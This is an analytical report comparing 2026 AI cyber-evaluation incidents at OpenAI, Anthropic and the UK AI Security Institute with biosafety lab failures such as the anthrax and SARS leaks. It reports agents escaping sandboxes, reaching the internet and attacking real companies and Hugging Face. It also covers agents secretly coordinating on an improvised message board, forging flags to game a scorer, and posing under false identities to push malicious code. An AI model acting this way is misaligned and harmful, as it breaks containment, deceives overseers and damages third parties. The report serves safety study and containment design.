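The OpenAI incident involved ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, the model receives a known software weakness and must build a working attack from it to retrieve a flag. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which act on a computer through a harness. Each run had reduced safeguards and its own sandbox with no direct internet access.

Programmers download packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public registries on the internet. OpenAI did not want its sandboxes to contact those registries, so it ran an internal package service on JFrog's Artifactory software. When an agent requested a package, the service fetched it from a public registry and kept a copy for the next agent that needed it.

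This arrangement kept the agents away from the public registries, but only by giving internet access to a service that the agents could reach. Many runs also shared the service and, by design, used the same login, so one agent could find a file that another had stored there. The service could therefore undermine the agents' isolation both from the internet and from one another.

### From the first messages to Hugging Face

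In its technical report, OpenAI traces the incident to training runs in May 2026. OpenAI had unintentionally set one agent an impossible task, to complete a spreadsheet using documents it could not reach. On 8 May the agent tried to make the package service fetch them and failed, but left a file behind. On 12 May an agent that lacked a protein database used the service to leave a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and wrote their own, and the service gradually became a message board. The login that OpenAI had given the agents was enough for them to use it this way.

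By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service, partly with help from information on the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access. OpenAI describes no action in response.

A month later, on 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about something probing machines across the research network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that its agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain the decision. The alert was probably hard to interpret because a hacking test is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking, so an alert can seem to show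 only that the test is working.

The agents then used the service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised account and other signs that an intruder had full control. They took the service offline and brought up a rebuilt version early on 6 July. New runs no longer received the shared login, and OpenAI blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. But the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although responders had identified it nine days earlier. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

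Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached a public website. That afternoon they set up a new message board, using a different feature of the service. On 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, so one of the main barriers failed. OpenAI's outbound network controls, another main barrier, blocked one of these agents from connecting directly to the internet, but the agent went through the package service instead, using a flaw that nobody had known about.

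The agents next targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and might have held material about the test. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July agents used such credentials, together with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, to run commands on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to the news site The Decoder.

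Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's staff to another ExploitGym run, and they began to shut the evaluation down. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

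### Why the agents looked for a way out

OpenAI found that the tasks agents discussed on the message board were mostly ones its models had never solved, and which may have had no solution. These made up 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) but 93% of the tasks discussed. A task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

This is a correlation, and the impossible tasks may have mattered partly because they kept agents running for longer. Agents that can't solve a task keep working on it, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board.

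OpenAI also found problems in the training of the internal research model that did most of the damage. In some training tasks, the model had earned rewards after breaking into parts of its environment, and such probing became more common during one of its training runs. OpenAI had also taught its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to improvised channels. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software used with OpenAI's released coding agent cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. The test setting, which included few instructions, therefore probably made the behaviour much more likely.

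OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour, and they spent six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model running with reduced safeguards, accounted for the rest. In total, the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

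The outside team agreed with OpenAI that impossible tasks had pushed the agents towards cheating, but disagreed about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They did not submit these flags, because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI was not running any such check, so it would have accepted the flags.

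The disagreement matters for prevention. Hiding the answers more carefully would help against agents looking for answers, but these agents already had them. It might have helped more to remove the impossible tasks, or to let an agent report that a task could not be done and give it credit when it was right.

Wijk and colleagues also cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had ever solved. Unless the estimate is too high, models had produced correct flags for at least 70 tasks that they could not have solved legitimately. Some of the successes that OpenAI recorded may therefore have been cheating too.

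The outside investigation is good evidence about how the agents behaved but not about how OpenAI responded. The team did rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it caught that model making mistakes. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified, although the cases the team found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigation did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the account of the May sighting, the June decision and the July repair rests on OpenAI alone. Much of that account is unflattering to the company, which makes it more believable.

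### What the two failures have in common

At Pirbright, responsibility for the drain was divided among a landlord, a tenant, a subtenant and a regulator, and Anderson concluded that nobody had taken a "whole picture" view of the risks. OpenAI had a similar problem even though it owned or controlled nearly everything involved. One team saw the message board in May and on-call staff saw it in June, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the board. Putting one organisation in charge of a shared service helps only if someone there collects what everybody else has noticed.

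Staff in both places knew about part of the danger before the accident. At Pirbright they knew that the pipes were old and that Merial's waste probably contained live virus, and either fact alone might have seemed tolerable. The July flaw in OpenAI's package service was new to everyone, including its manufacturer. But OpenAI staff had seen forbidden internet access in May, and by 27 June they had seen agents using the service to move around the network. These incidents gave them reason to suspect that the agents would look for another flaw.

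OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, but staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so an earlier warning is of little use without a rule about when to stop.

Both organisations also restarted work after a repair and then had another failure. The government allowed Merial to resume vaccine production on 6 November 2007, after improvements to the drains. On 19 November a faulty valve again released live virus into the drainage system, but this time the drain contained it. The restart was still premature in one respect. The institute told Anderson that nobody had informed it of Merial's return to production, although the licence required it and Merial to agree on how to share information.

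Engineers at Pirbright improved a barrier that would hold the virus whatever went wrong upstream, so it still worked when a valve failed unexpectedly. OpenAI, by contrast, mostly closed the specific routes its agents had used. The rebuilt service still had a path to the internet, and agents could still use it to leave information for one another. OpenAI had only a day or two of evidence about the administrator break-in, and some of its research needed packages. But it could have kept cyber evaluations switched off for longer, or given them a fixed set of packages from a server with no outside connection. After 20 July it removed the service from that research environment, and its later rules for high-risk runs forbid even indirect internet access.

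The drain and the package service were both sources of common-cause failure, as the waste-gas treatment at Lanzhou was. Suppose that each of two barriers fails in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail in one run in 10,000. But if a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, they fail together in about 11 runs in 10,000, and a designer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 11.

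The message board made matters worse, because agents could pass on what they found. If 1,200 agents each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out and couldn't communicate, one or two would probably escape. If the first to succeed could tell the rest, there would be about a 70% chance that all 1,200 could get out. These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles what happened on 11 July. After one agent had shown that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers and another had posted the method, hundreds switched to the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in.

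The contamination also persisted. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage and used them to regain administrator control. The later agents had not taken part in the original break-in, but they used the same service.

### A passive leak and an active search

OpenAI had better evidence of how its leak happened than the investigators at Pirbright did. Virus in the soil leaves no record of how it got there, so the Pirbright investigators had to infer the route from rainfall, camera footage and the state of the pipes. OpenAI had system logs and transcripts of what most of the agents did and much of their reasoning, so it could reconstruct the route in detail within weeks.

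The more important difference is that OpenAI's agents searched for a weakness, whereas the virus went wherever the water carried it. The pipes had probably leaked for a long time before rain, digging and traffic happened to carry the virus to a farm. The agents tested the service repeatedly, kept notes on what worked and tried something else when a request failed. They exploited a weakness in the rebuilt package service in less than two days, while one in a drain might have stayed harmless for years.

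Partial repairs may also do less to contain AI agents than to contain a virus. Replacing half of the cracked sections in a drain should reduce the leakage, perhaps by about half, but blocking one of two routes out of a sandbox may only delay agents that are looking for both. Evaluators do have an option that vaccine makers lack, because they can change the task. OpenAI could have given its agents less reason to leave the sandbox by removing the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved.

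## Barriers assumed to be closed: live anthrax shipments and Anthropic's open test environment

Anthropic's models had an open internet connection from the start, though neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew, whereas OpenAI's agents first had to find a flaw in a package service. US government laboratories have made a similar mistake with anthrax. In 2014, one moved samples out of high containment without properly confirming that the bacteria in them were dead, and in 2015 another learned that it had been shipping live spores to its customers for more than a decade.

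This kind of mistake can undo several protections at once. People who believe a sample is dead take off their respirators, and people who believe a sandbox has no internet connection have little reason to watch for outside traffic.

### How inactivation and viability tests work

Researchers often need a pathogen's proteins or DNA but not a live pathogen, so they inactivate it and study it in an ordinary laboratory. The usual methods are heat, radiation and chemicals. Heat is cheap and kills most pathogens quickly, but it can ruin the proteins. Gamma radiation breaks up the DNA and largely spares the proteins, although some organisms resist it. Many chemicals work only on particular pathogens.

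*Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, is especially hard to inactivate because it forms spores, which are thick-walled resting cells. A treatment may kill every growing cell in a sample and still leave some spores alive.

Staff can check a treatment with a viability test, or sterility test. They spread part of the treated sample on a plate of nutrients and wait. If bacteria grow, the treatment has failed. If none grow, that is much weaker evidence that it worked, because the part they tested may have contained no survivors, or the survivors may be too damaged to grow in the time allowed.

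### The CDC exposure in 2014

The CDC (2014) described its own accident in an internal review. One of its bioterrorism laboratories in Atlanta was testing whether a machine that identifies bacteria from their proteins could detect anthrax faster than existing methods. On 5 June 2014, a scientist working there at BSL-3 prepared protein extracts from eight select agents, including anthrax.

The laboratory borrowed its method from CDC colleagues who studied *Brucella*. The method consisted of ethanol, ten minutes in strong formic acid, and then a solvent. The colleagues had found that it killed three species of *Brucella*, but *Brucella*, unlike anthrax, does not form spores. The scientist assumed that the method would also work on anthrax. Another research group had already published evidence that it didn't, and had used a fine filter to remove the spores.

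After the ten minutes in acid, the scientist and a colleague spread portions of the extracts on 16 plates. The *Brucella* team left its plates for 48 hours, but the scientist had understood from a telephone call that 24 hours were enough. Nothing had grown after 24 hours, so the scientist moved the extracts to a BSL-2 laboratory next door and, over the following week, took material from them to two more BSL-2 laboratories.

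The scientist had planned to sterilise the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the steriliser door and put them back in the incubator. Eight days after the experiment, the colleague took the plates out and found anthrax growing on one. According to the CDC, nobody would have discovered the problem if staff had destroyed the plates on schedule.

Up to 70 CDC staff might have been exposed, but none fell ill. The extracts that left high containment were probably safer than the sample on the plate, because they had spent 24 hours in the chemicals rather than ten minutes. In later experiments, the 24-hour treatment killed all the growing cells, but four colonies grew from a batch of 50,000 treated spores. The CDC concluded that exposure was extremely unlikely but not impossible.

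Even a 48-hour wait might not have prevented the accident, because acid carried over onto the plates could have slowed the growth of any surviving bacteria. Staff were relying on a test that nobody had shown to work after acid treatment.

The laboratories that received the extracts had no rule requiring written proof that incoming material was dead. The CDC laboratory that sent them had a procedure for such proof, but only for DNA. In 2006 it had sent anthrax DNA samples to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which tested them on arrival and found live bacteria. The CDC laboratory then introduced new checks for DNA samples. In 2014 the scientist knew that colleagues always filtered anthrax DNA before it left the BSL-3 area, but assumed that proteins didn't need filtering because the borrowed method had no such step. Like OpenAI's repairs to its package service, the 2006 fix dealt with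 the last failure but left similar ones possible.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, produced inactivated anthrax on a much larger scale, for laboratories developing defences against biological weapons. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) describes how Dugway treated 86 lots of spores with gamma radiation between 2004 and 2015, tested each for survivors and issued each with a "death certificate". On 22 May 2015 a private company told the CDC that it had found live spores in one of the shipments. Dugway still had material from 33 of the lots. Its staff retested them with a new CDC method and found live spores in 17.

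The number of laboratories known to be affected grew as investigators traced the samples. The Defense Department's review in July counted 86 laboratories that had received live material directly from Dugway. *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*, an article from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, reported another 97 that had received it from those laboratories. By December the total was 194, across all 50 states and nine foreign countries. The true total may be higher, because Dugway had nothing left to retest from the other 53 lots. The concentrations were low, and no infections were identified.

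The July review blamed the viability test more than the radiation. Dugway tested only 5% of each sample, the smallest share among the department's four anthrax laboratories. It also began the test very soon after irradiation, although injured spores can be slow to start growing.

Testing 5% of a sample can easily miss live spores. If ten remain, scattered at random, each has a 95% chance of being outside the tested portion, so the chance of missing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Even with 45 live spores, the test would miss them all about one time in ten. If injuries stop half of the spores in the tested portion from growing in time, the chance of missing all ten rises to 78%. Testing half of the sample would catch at least one of ten healthy spores 99.9% of the time, but it would use up half of the product. To be certain, Dugway would have had to test the whole sample, leaving nothing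 to ship. The U.S. Army therefore objected to the legal standard, under which a single live spore makes a sample a select agent.

Dugway's routine made a weak test even less reliable. A senior official there told auditors that if bacteria grew after the standard dose, staff irradiated the sample again and retested it until it passed. The extra radiation presumably killed more spores, but each retest gave a sample with a few survivors another chance to pass. Staff also used the standard dose on far more spores at a time than the experiments supporting that dose had covered.

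Repeated failures of this kind did not lead anyone at Dugway to review the method. According to BuzzFeed's report on a Pentagon briefing, Dugway officials told investigators that spores survived irradiation 2% to 3% of the time, but the investigators found the true figure was 21%. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, said this "should have told someone that something was wrong."

The official reviews disagree about the staff's conduct. In July the Pentagon's reviewers thought that personnel "appear to have followed their own protocols correctly", according to Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015). In December the U.S. Army found that staff did not always follow the rules, and that some had "manipulated and carelessly generated" documents used to certify that the anthrax was dead. The Army's account deserves more weight because its investigators had spent a week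 at Dugway and were looking specifically at responsibility.

They still could not identify a single cause. Spores may be able to repair radiation damage over time, and some of the lots were ten years old when Dugway retested them. If the spores did recover, they might have passed even a better test on the original day, and a certificate that was accurate when signed could have been wrong by the time a customer relied on it.

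### What auditors found about inactivation protocols

For *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to find out how often inactivation failed from 2003 to 2015. The Federal Select Agent Program at first gave the auditors a list of 10 incidents, and they found 11 more in the program's database. The reporting form had no category for failed inactivation until 2017, so officials could not easily search for such cases.

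Eight of the 21 incidents involved anthrax, and 15 involved chemical treatment alone. In six, the protocol was flawed or nobody had checked that it worked in that laboratory. In another four, staff did not follow a protocol they had already shown to work. Five involved equipment or other problems such as mislabelling. In five, staff skipped the viability test or moved the sample before the test was finished. Nobody knows how many times laboratories inactivated pathogens over those years, so the auditors could not calculate a failure rate.

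Some of the cases closely resemble the CDC's. In 2010 a private laboratory tried to inactivate Eastern equine encephalitis virus, which can cause fatal brain inflammation, with another laboratory's chemical treatment. It didn't check that the treatment worked under its own conditions, and it sent live virus to a second laboratory. At one university, a heating block did not reach the right temperature, and staff removed live bacteria from high containment without testing whether any had survived. Officials there said they had done this step "thousands of times" and the samples had always been dead.

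Published methods can also be wrong. In 2004, researchers reported that a commercial chemical buffer inactivated certain pathogens, and some high-containment laboratories began to use it. Years later, other researchers found that it failed to inactivate Ebola virus in 67% of samples. GAO identified at least one laboratory whose policy was to use the buffer without a viability test.

At the time, the Select Agent Program accepted a published method as validated if a laboratory followed it exactly. The experts the auditors consulted wanted each laboratory to reproduce a method itself before relying on it. The encephalitis and Ebola cases support that requirement, although meeting it would take time and money. By late 2020 the agencies had issued clearer definitions and new guidance, and GAO considered all of its recommendations implemented. These changes don't show that failures have become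 rarer, but the new reporting category should make failures easier to count.

### What Anthropic found in July 2026

OpenAI disclosed its break-out on 21 July 2026. On 23 July Anthropic began to search its own records and stopped all its cyber evaluations after seeing transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Together they involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

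All six runs took place in, or in contact with, environments built by Irregular. In the prompt, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. It set no limits on where they could look for the flag. The internet connection was open because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". In their published accounts, neither company says which of them was responsible for closing it.

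Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious damage. In four runs it had trouble reaching its simulated target, then found a real company on the internet with the same name. It broke in, took login credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of data from a live business system. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. It generally treated the company as a permitted target because the name matched and the site was reachable.

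During its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a document that told a fictional company's staff to install a certain Python package. No such package existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so the model set out to publish a malicious one under that name. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account and thought it needed a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to find money for a phone number. After hundreds of actions, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to scan them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

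The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, could not reach its fictional target either. It scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application, partly by reading credentials from an exposed debug page. Later it identified the target as real, because the machine it had entered belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

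These attacks used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, but neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its disclosure had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's first search also missed a case, because the AI agent it used to pick out runs that might have had internet access overlooked some that did. Staff found the transcripts of those runs in August while gathering material for METR. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The corrected total is four incidents in seven runs, beginning three months earlier than Anthropic first reported.

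The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cyber evaluations. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring because the search covered far more than the first one, but the company could check only a small part of it by hand, and an automated search had already failed once.

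### Irregular's account

Irregular published its own findings in mid-August in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which deals mainly with the company whose name matched a fictional target. Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented name does not belong to a real business or website, but they missed this one because the real domain was obscure. The instructions gave the models the fictional target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation. Incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests.

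The company argues that such incidents are hard to spot in the logs because ordinary monitoring tools flag almost everything a model does in a hacking test. OpenAI's on-call staff probably faced the same difficulty in June, but it matters less in an environment that should have no internet connection. Any successful connection to a public address there shows that something has gone wrong, so monitoring doesn't require judging whether an attack is legitimate.

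Other customers were also affected. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website because of the same open connection and a matching name. Meta reported a similar breach, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. One supplier's mistake therefore exposed the tests of three competing developers, which makes it another common-cause failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls it a problem in the evaluation supply chain.

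Irregular maintains that the disclosures all concern one underlying issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its three original incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

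Woodward also noticed that Irregular gave three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, the obscurity of the domain, and the possibility that someone registers a domain after engineers have designed a test. Irregular proposes checking names again before each run, which would help mainly with newly registered domains. It would not have stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package or the research model from scanning systems belonging to thousands of strangers. A matching name would have been harmless in a closed environment.

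### Operational failure or misbehaving models?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure here means that a model's own dispositions lead it to act against its developer's intentions. Anthropic argued that the models had been told there was no open connection, so when they used one, they could arguably take what they found for part of the simulation.

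A month later, Anthropic changed its position in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It still described a failure of operational security and admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, but it also identified two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep treating the internet as simulated. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

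In September the company published experiments to support this view and withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed, which it had based on what the models wrote in their reasoning. In one experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real only about 1% of the time.

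A second experiment tested whether better evidence would have changed what Mythos 5 did. Researchers went back to the point just before it committed to uploading the package and added signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45%, about as often as before. When the researchers inserted a plain statement that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

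These results suggest that the false prompt doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior. However, they come from edited transcripts, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the answers. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

The evidence against Opus 4.7 is weaker, since it became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model looks worse than it did in July. It did not stop in most replays, so it may have left the real company alone by luck.

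The open connection explains how the models reached real companies, and the models' dispositions help explain why most of them kept going. But Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so containment standards should prioritize isolation.

### Why nobody noticed sooner

In both the Dugway shipments and the work between Anthropic and Irregular, one organisation relied on another's assurance. Dugway's certificates were at least based on a test, although a poor one. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path among the steps that could have prevented its incidents, which suggests that neither company had done it.

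Recipients did catch live anthrax when they checked for it. Lawrence Livermore found it in a shipment from the CDC in 2006, and a private company found it in one from Dugway in 2015. But by then Dugway had been sending out live spores for over a decade, and most recipients presumably trusted the certificate. Anthropic was in the same position as those recipients, because it was running its models in an environment that somebody else had built. Its staff had spent months tightening the company's security before the incidents, but Anthropic acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

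Many uneventful results may have added to the false confidence. If a model never tries to leave a sandbox, its run will look the same whether the connection is open or closed. Similarly, the university had heated its samples thousands of times, but its earlier successes didn't show whether the block was hot enough that day. The CDC found its mistake because of a problem with a door, and Anthropic found its own because a competitor had published an account of a different failure.

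Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access also affected how its models interpreted what they saw, because it gave them a reason to dismiss evidence of a connection. Labelling live anthrax as dead, by contrast, doesn't make the anthrax itself more dangerous. Anthropic thinks the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had been accurate.

Evaluators can test a sandbox as often as they like, whereas microbiologists use up part of a sample with each viability test. Trying to load a public web page would probably have exposed the open connection in the Opus 4.7 evaluation, where the sandbox had direct internet access. But a failed connection does not prove that a sandbox is closed, just as a culture plate with no growth does not prove that a sample is dead. The same test might have missed the problem in the Mythos 5 evaluation, because that model first reached the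 internet with credentials it had found during the exercise.

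## Work done with too little containment: SARS in 2003–2004 and the UK AI Security Institute in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute attacked real people even though the barriers around the test worked as designed. Staff had opened the sandbox's internet connection on purpose, so trying to load a web page from inside it would not have revealed a fault. In a comparable failure in 2004, researchers in Beijing caught the SARS virus in an ordinary laboratory that was not built to contain it. In both cases, the work needed stronger barriers, and repairing the existing ones would not have helped.

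### SARS in three laboratories

SARS, a severe pneumonia that spreads from person to person, made more than 8,000 people ill in 2002 and 2003 and killed nearly 800. By July 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) considered the epidemic contained, but many laboratories still held the virus. The WHO advised them to grow it only at BSL-3. Over the next ten months, researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught SARS at work.

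In the Singapore case, a 27-year-old graduate student caught SARS while working on West Nile virus. On 23 August 2003 he used a BSL-3 laboratory at the government's Environmental Health Institute, which also grew the SARS virus, and he fell ill three days later. A review panel appointed by the Ministry of Health concluded that SARS virus had contaminated his West Nile samples, and it blamed poor laboratory standards. The student recovered and infected nobody else.

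On paper, BSL-3 was the right level for both the SARS virus and West Nile virus. But even a faultless BSL-3 room only keeps microbes from escaping, and doesn't prevent one virus from contaminating samples of another inside the room. A student who thinks a tube contains only West Nile virus also has less reason to worry about inhaling its contents. Singapore therefore fits the pattern only in part, because the laboratory needed stricter separation between projects, which a higher level would not necessarily have provided.

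The clearer case is Beijing, where two researchers at the National Institute of Virology fell ill in the spring of 2004, a 26-year-old graduate student on 25 March and a 31-year-old man on 17 April. Neither was known to have experimented with live SARS virus. The official Chinese inquiry concluded that staff had taken supposedly inactivated virus out of high containment and used it in an ordinary laboratory that studied diarrhoea viruses, without confirming that the inactivation had worked.

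When the WHO announced in May that the outbreak was over, its experts had not traced it to a single source or mistake, although they had serious concerns about where staff handled and stored the virus. The inquiry's explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. SARS symptoms usually begin within about ten days of infection, and the two researchers fell ill 23 days apart, so they are very unlikely to have caught the virus on the same occasion. Live virus was therefore probably in the wrong place more than once.

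The student travelled by train between Beijing and her home province of Anhui while she was ill. Her mother, who looked after her, caught the virus and died. A nurse in Beijing also caught it and passed it to five others. Nine people were infected, including the second researcher, and seven of them had never worked with the virus. Health authorities did not recognise the outbreak until late April, about four weeks after the student's first symptoms.

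The CDC made much the same mistake with anthrax ten years later, but anthrax rarely spreads between people, so only the exposed staff were in danger. The right containment level for a piece of work depends on both how likely the other precautions are to fail and how far the hazard can spread if they do.

The infection in Taipei happened inside a BSL-4 laboratory, a higher level than the WHO asked for. In December 2003 a military scientist there found that waste had leaked inside a sealed transfer chamber. He sprayed it with alcohol, opened the chamber and cleaned it himself. He then flew to a conference in Singapore and back before his illness was diagnosed, but nobody else caught it. The containment level was high enough, but he bypassed it by opening the chamber. Moving the Beijing work to BSL-3 would probably have prevented that outbreak, but the Taipei laboratory was already at the highest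 level.

### A cyber range with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an established cyber range with a new one, according to its *Incident Report*. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. Staff gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

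Both choices were standard in the institute's cyber tests. The institute already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so the models had the freest internet access in the tests where their task was to break into computers.

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3%). The other five models had 44 runs in total and did not act out of scope in any of them.

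Anthropic had found a far smaller share in its own records, but most of its runs presumably had no working internet connection. The institute's percentages are closer to how often a model misuses a connection when it has one, which is the rate that matters for containment. They are still rough, because the runs were few and influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. Because the institute's agents could use a public website, they did not have to improvise a message board inside a package service, as OpenAI's agents had.

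In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which involves planting harmful code in software that the real target will later install. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 found a test machine contacting GitHub and guessed that the machine would download software from there. It chose a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test, submitted a malicious change under a false identity and emailed the maintainers, posing as a human user.

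An outside developer ran some of Mythos 5's code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The model used a second false identity to vouch for the change. When a reviewer objected, it called the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to fix it while trying to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainers never accepted the change. The model kept pressing them until it reached the limit on how much text it could process, which ended the run.

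The institute found no evidence of real harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. The people who were vigilant did not work for the institute and did not know that its containment relied on them.

The two organisations' accounts differ on one point. UK AISI reported that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's systems. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic examined the eight other Mythos 5 runs and found that in six of them the model had repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. The institute may not count attempts to get into a machine the agent was already using as attacks. If it does, its statement understates what the model did.

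### Three days and one hour

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious change on GitHub. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

That was a quick response to the alert, particularly compared with OpenAI's decision in June to let its evaluation continue after one. But the agents' out-of-scope behaviour had begun before the alert, on 25 July. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring caught the agent because the agent had used Tor to get round GitHub's restrictions. If GitHub had let the agent sign up over an ordinary connection, the same monitoring might have recorded only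 a test machine visiting a popular website, which the rules of the test allowed.

Still, an alarm on network traffic does not depend on what the model writes about its own actions. Anthropic concluded that one of its automated monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Tor traffic is just as suspicious when the model has concluded that its target is simulated.

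Anthropic also believes that the safeguards on Fable 5, its generally available model, would have flagged the GitHub attack immediately. Nobody can confirm this from the incident, because those safeguards were off. Scientific American quoted OpenAI as responding that the tests took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use." That is true for the general public, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited security organisations without Fable 5's classifiers. The absence of those classifiers, one of the two unusual conditions in the tests, is therefore normal for these customers.

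The institute has since searched about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour that it might have missed.

### A risk judgement that went out of date

With earlier models, the institute had judged the risk of internet access acceptable in return for a more realistic test. It now admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

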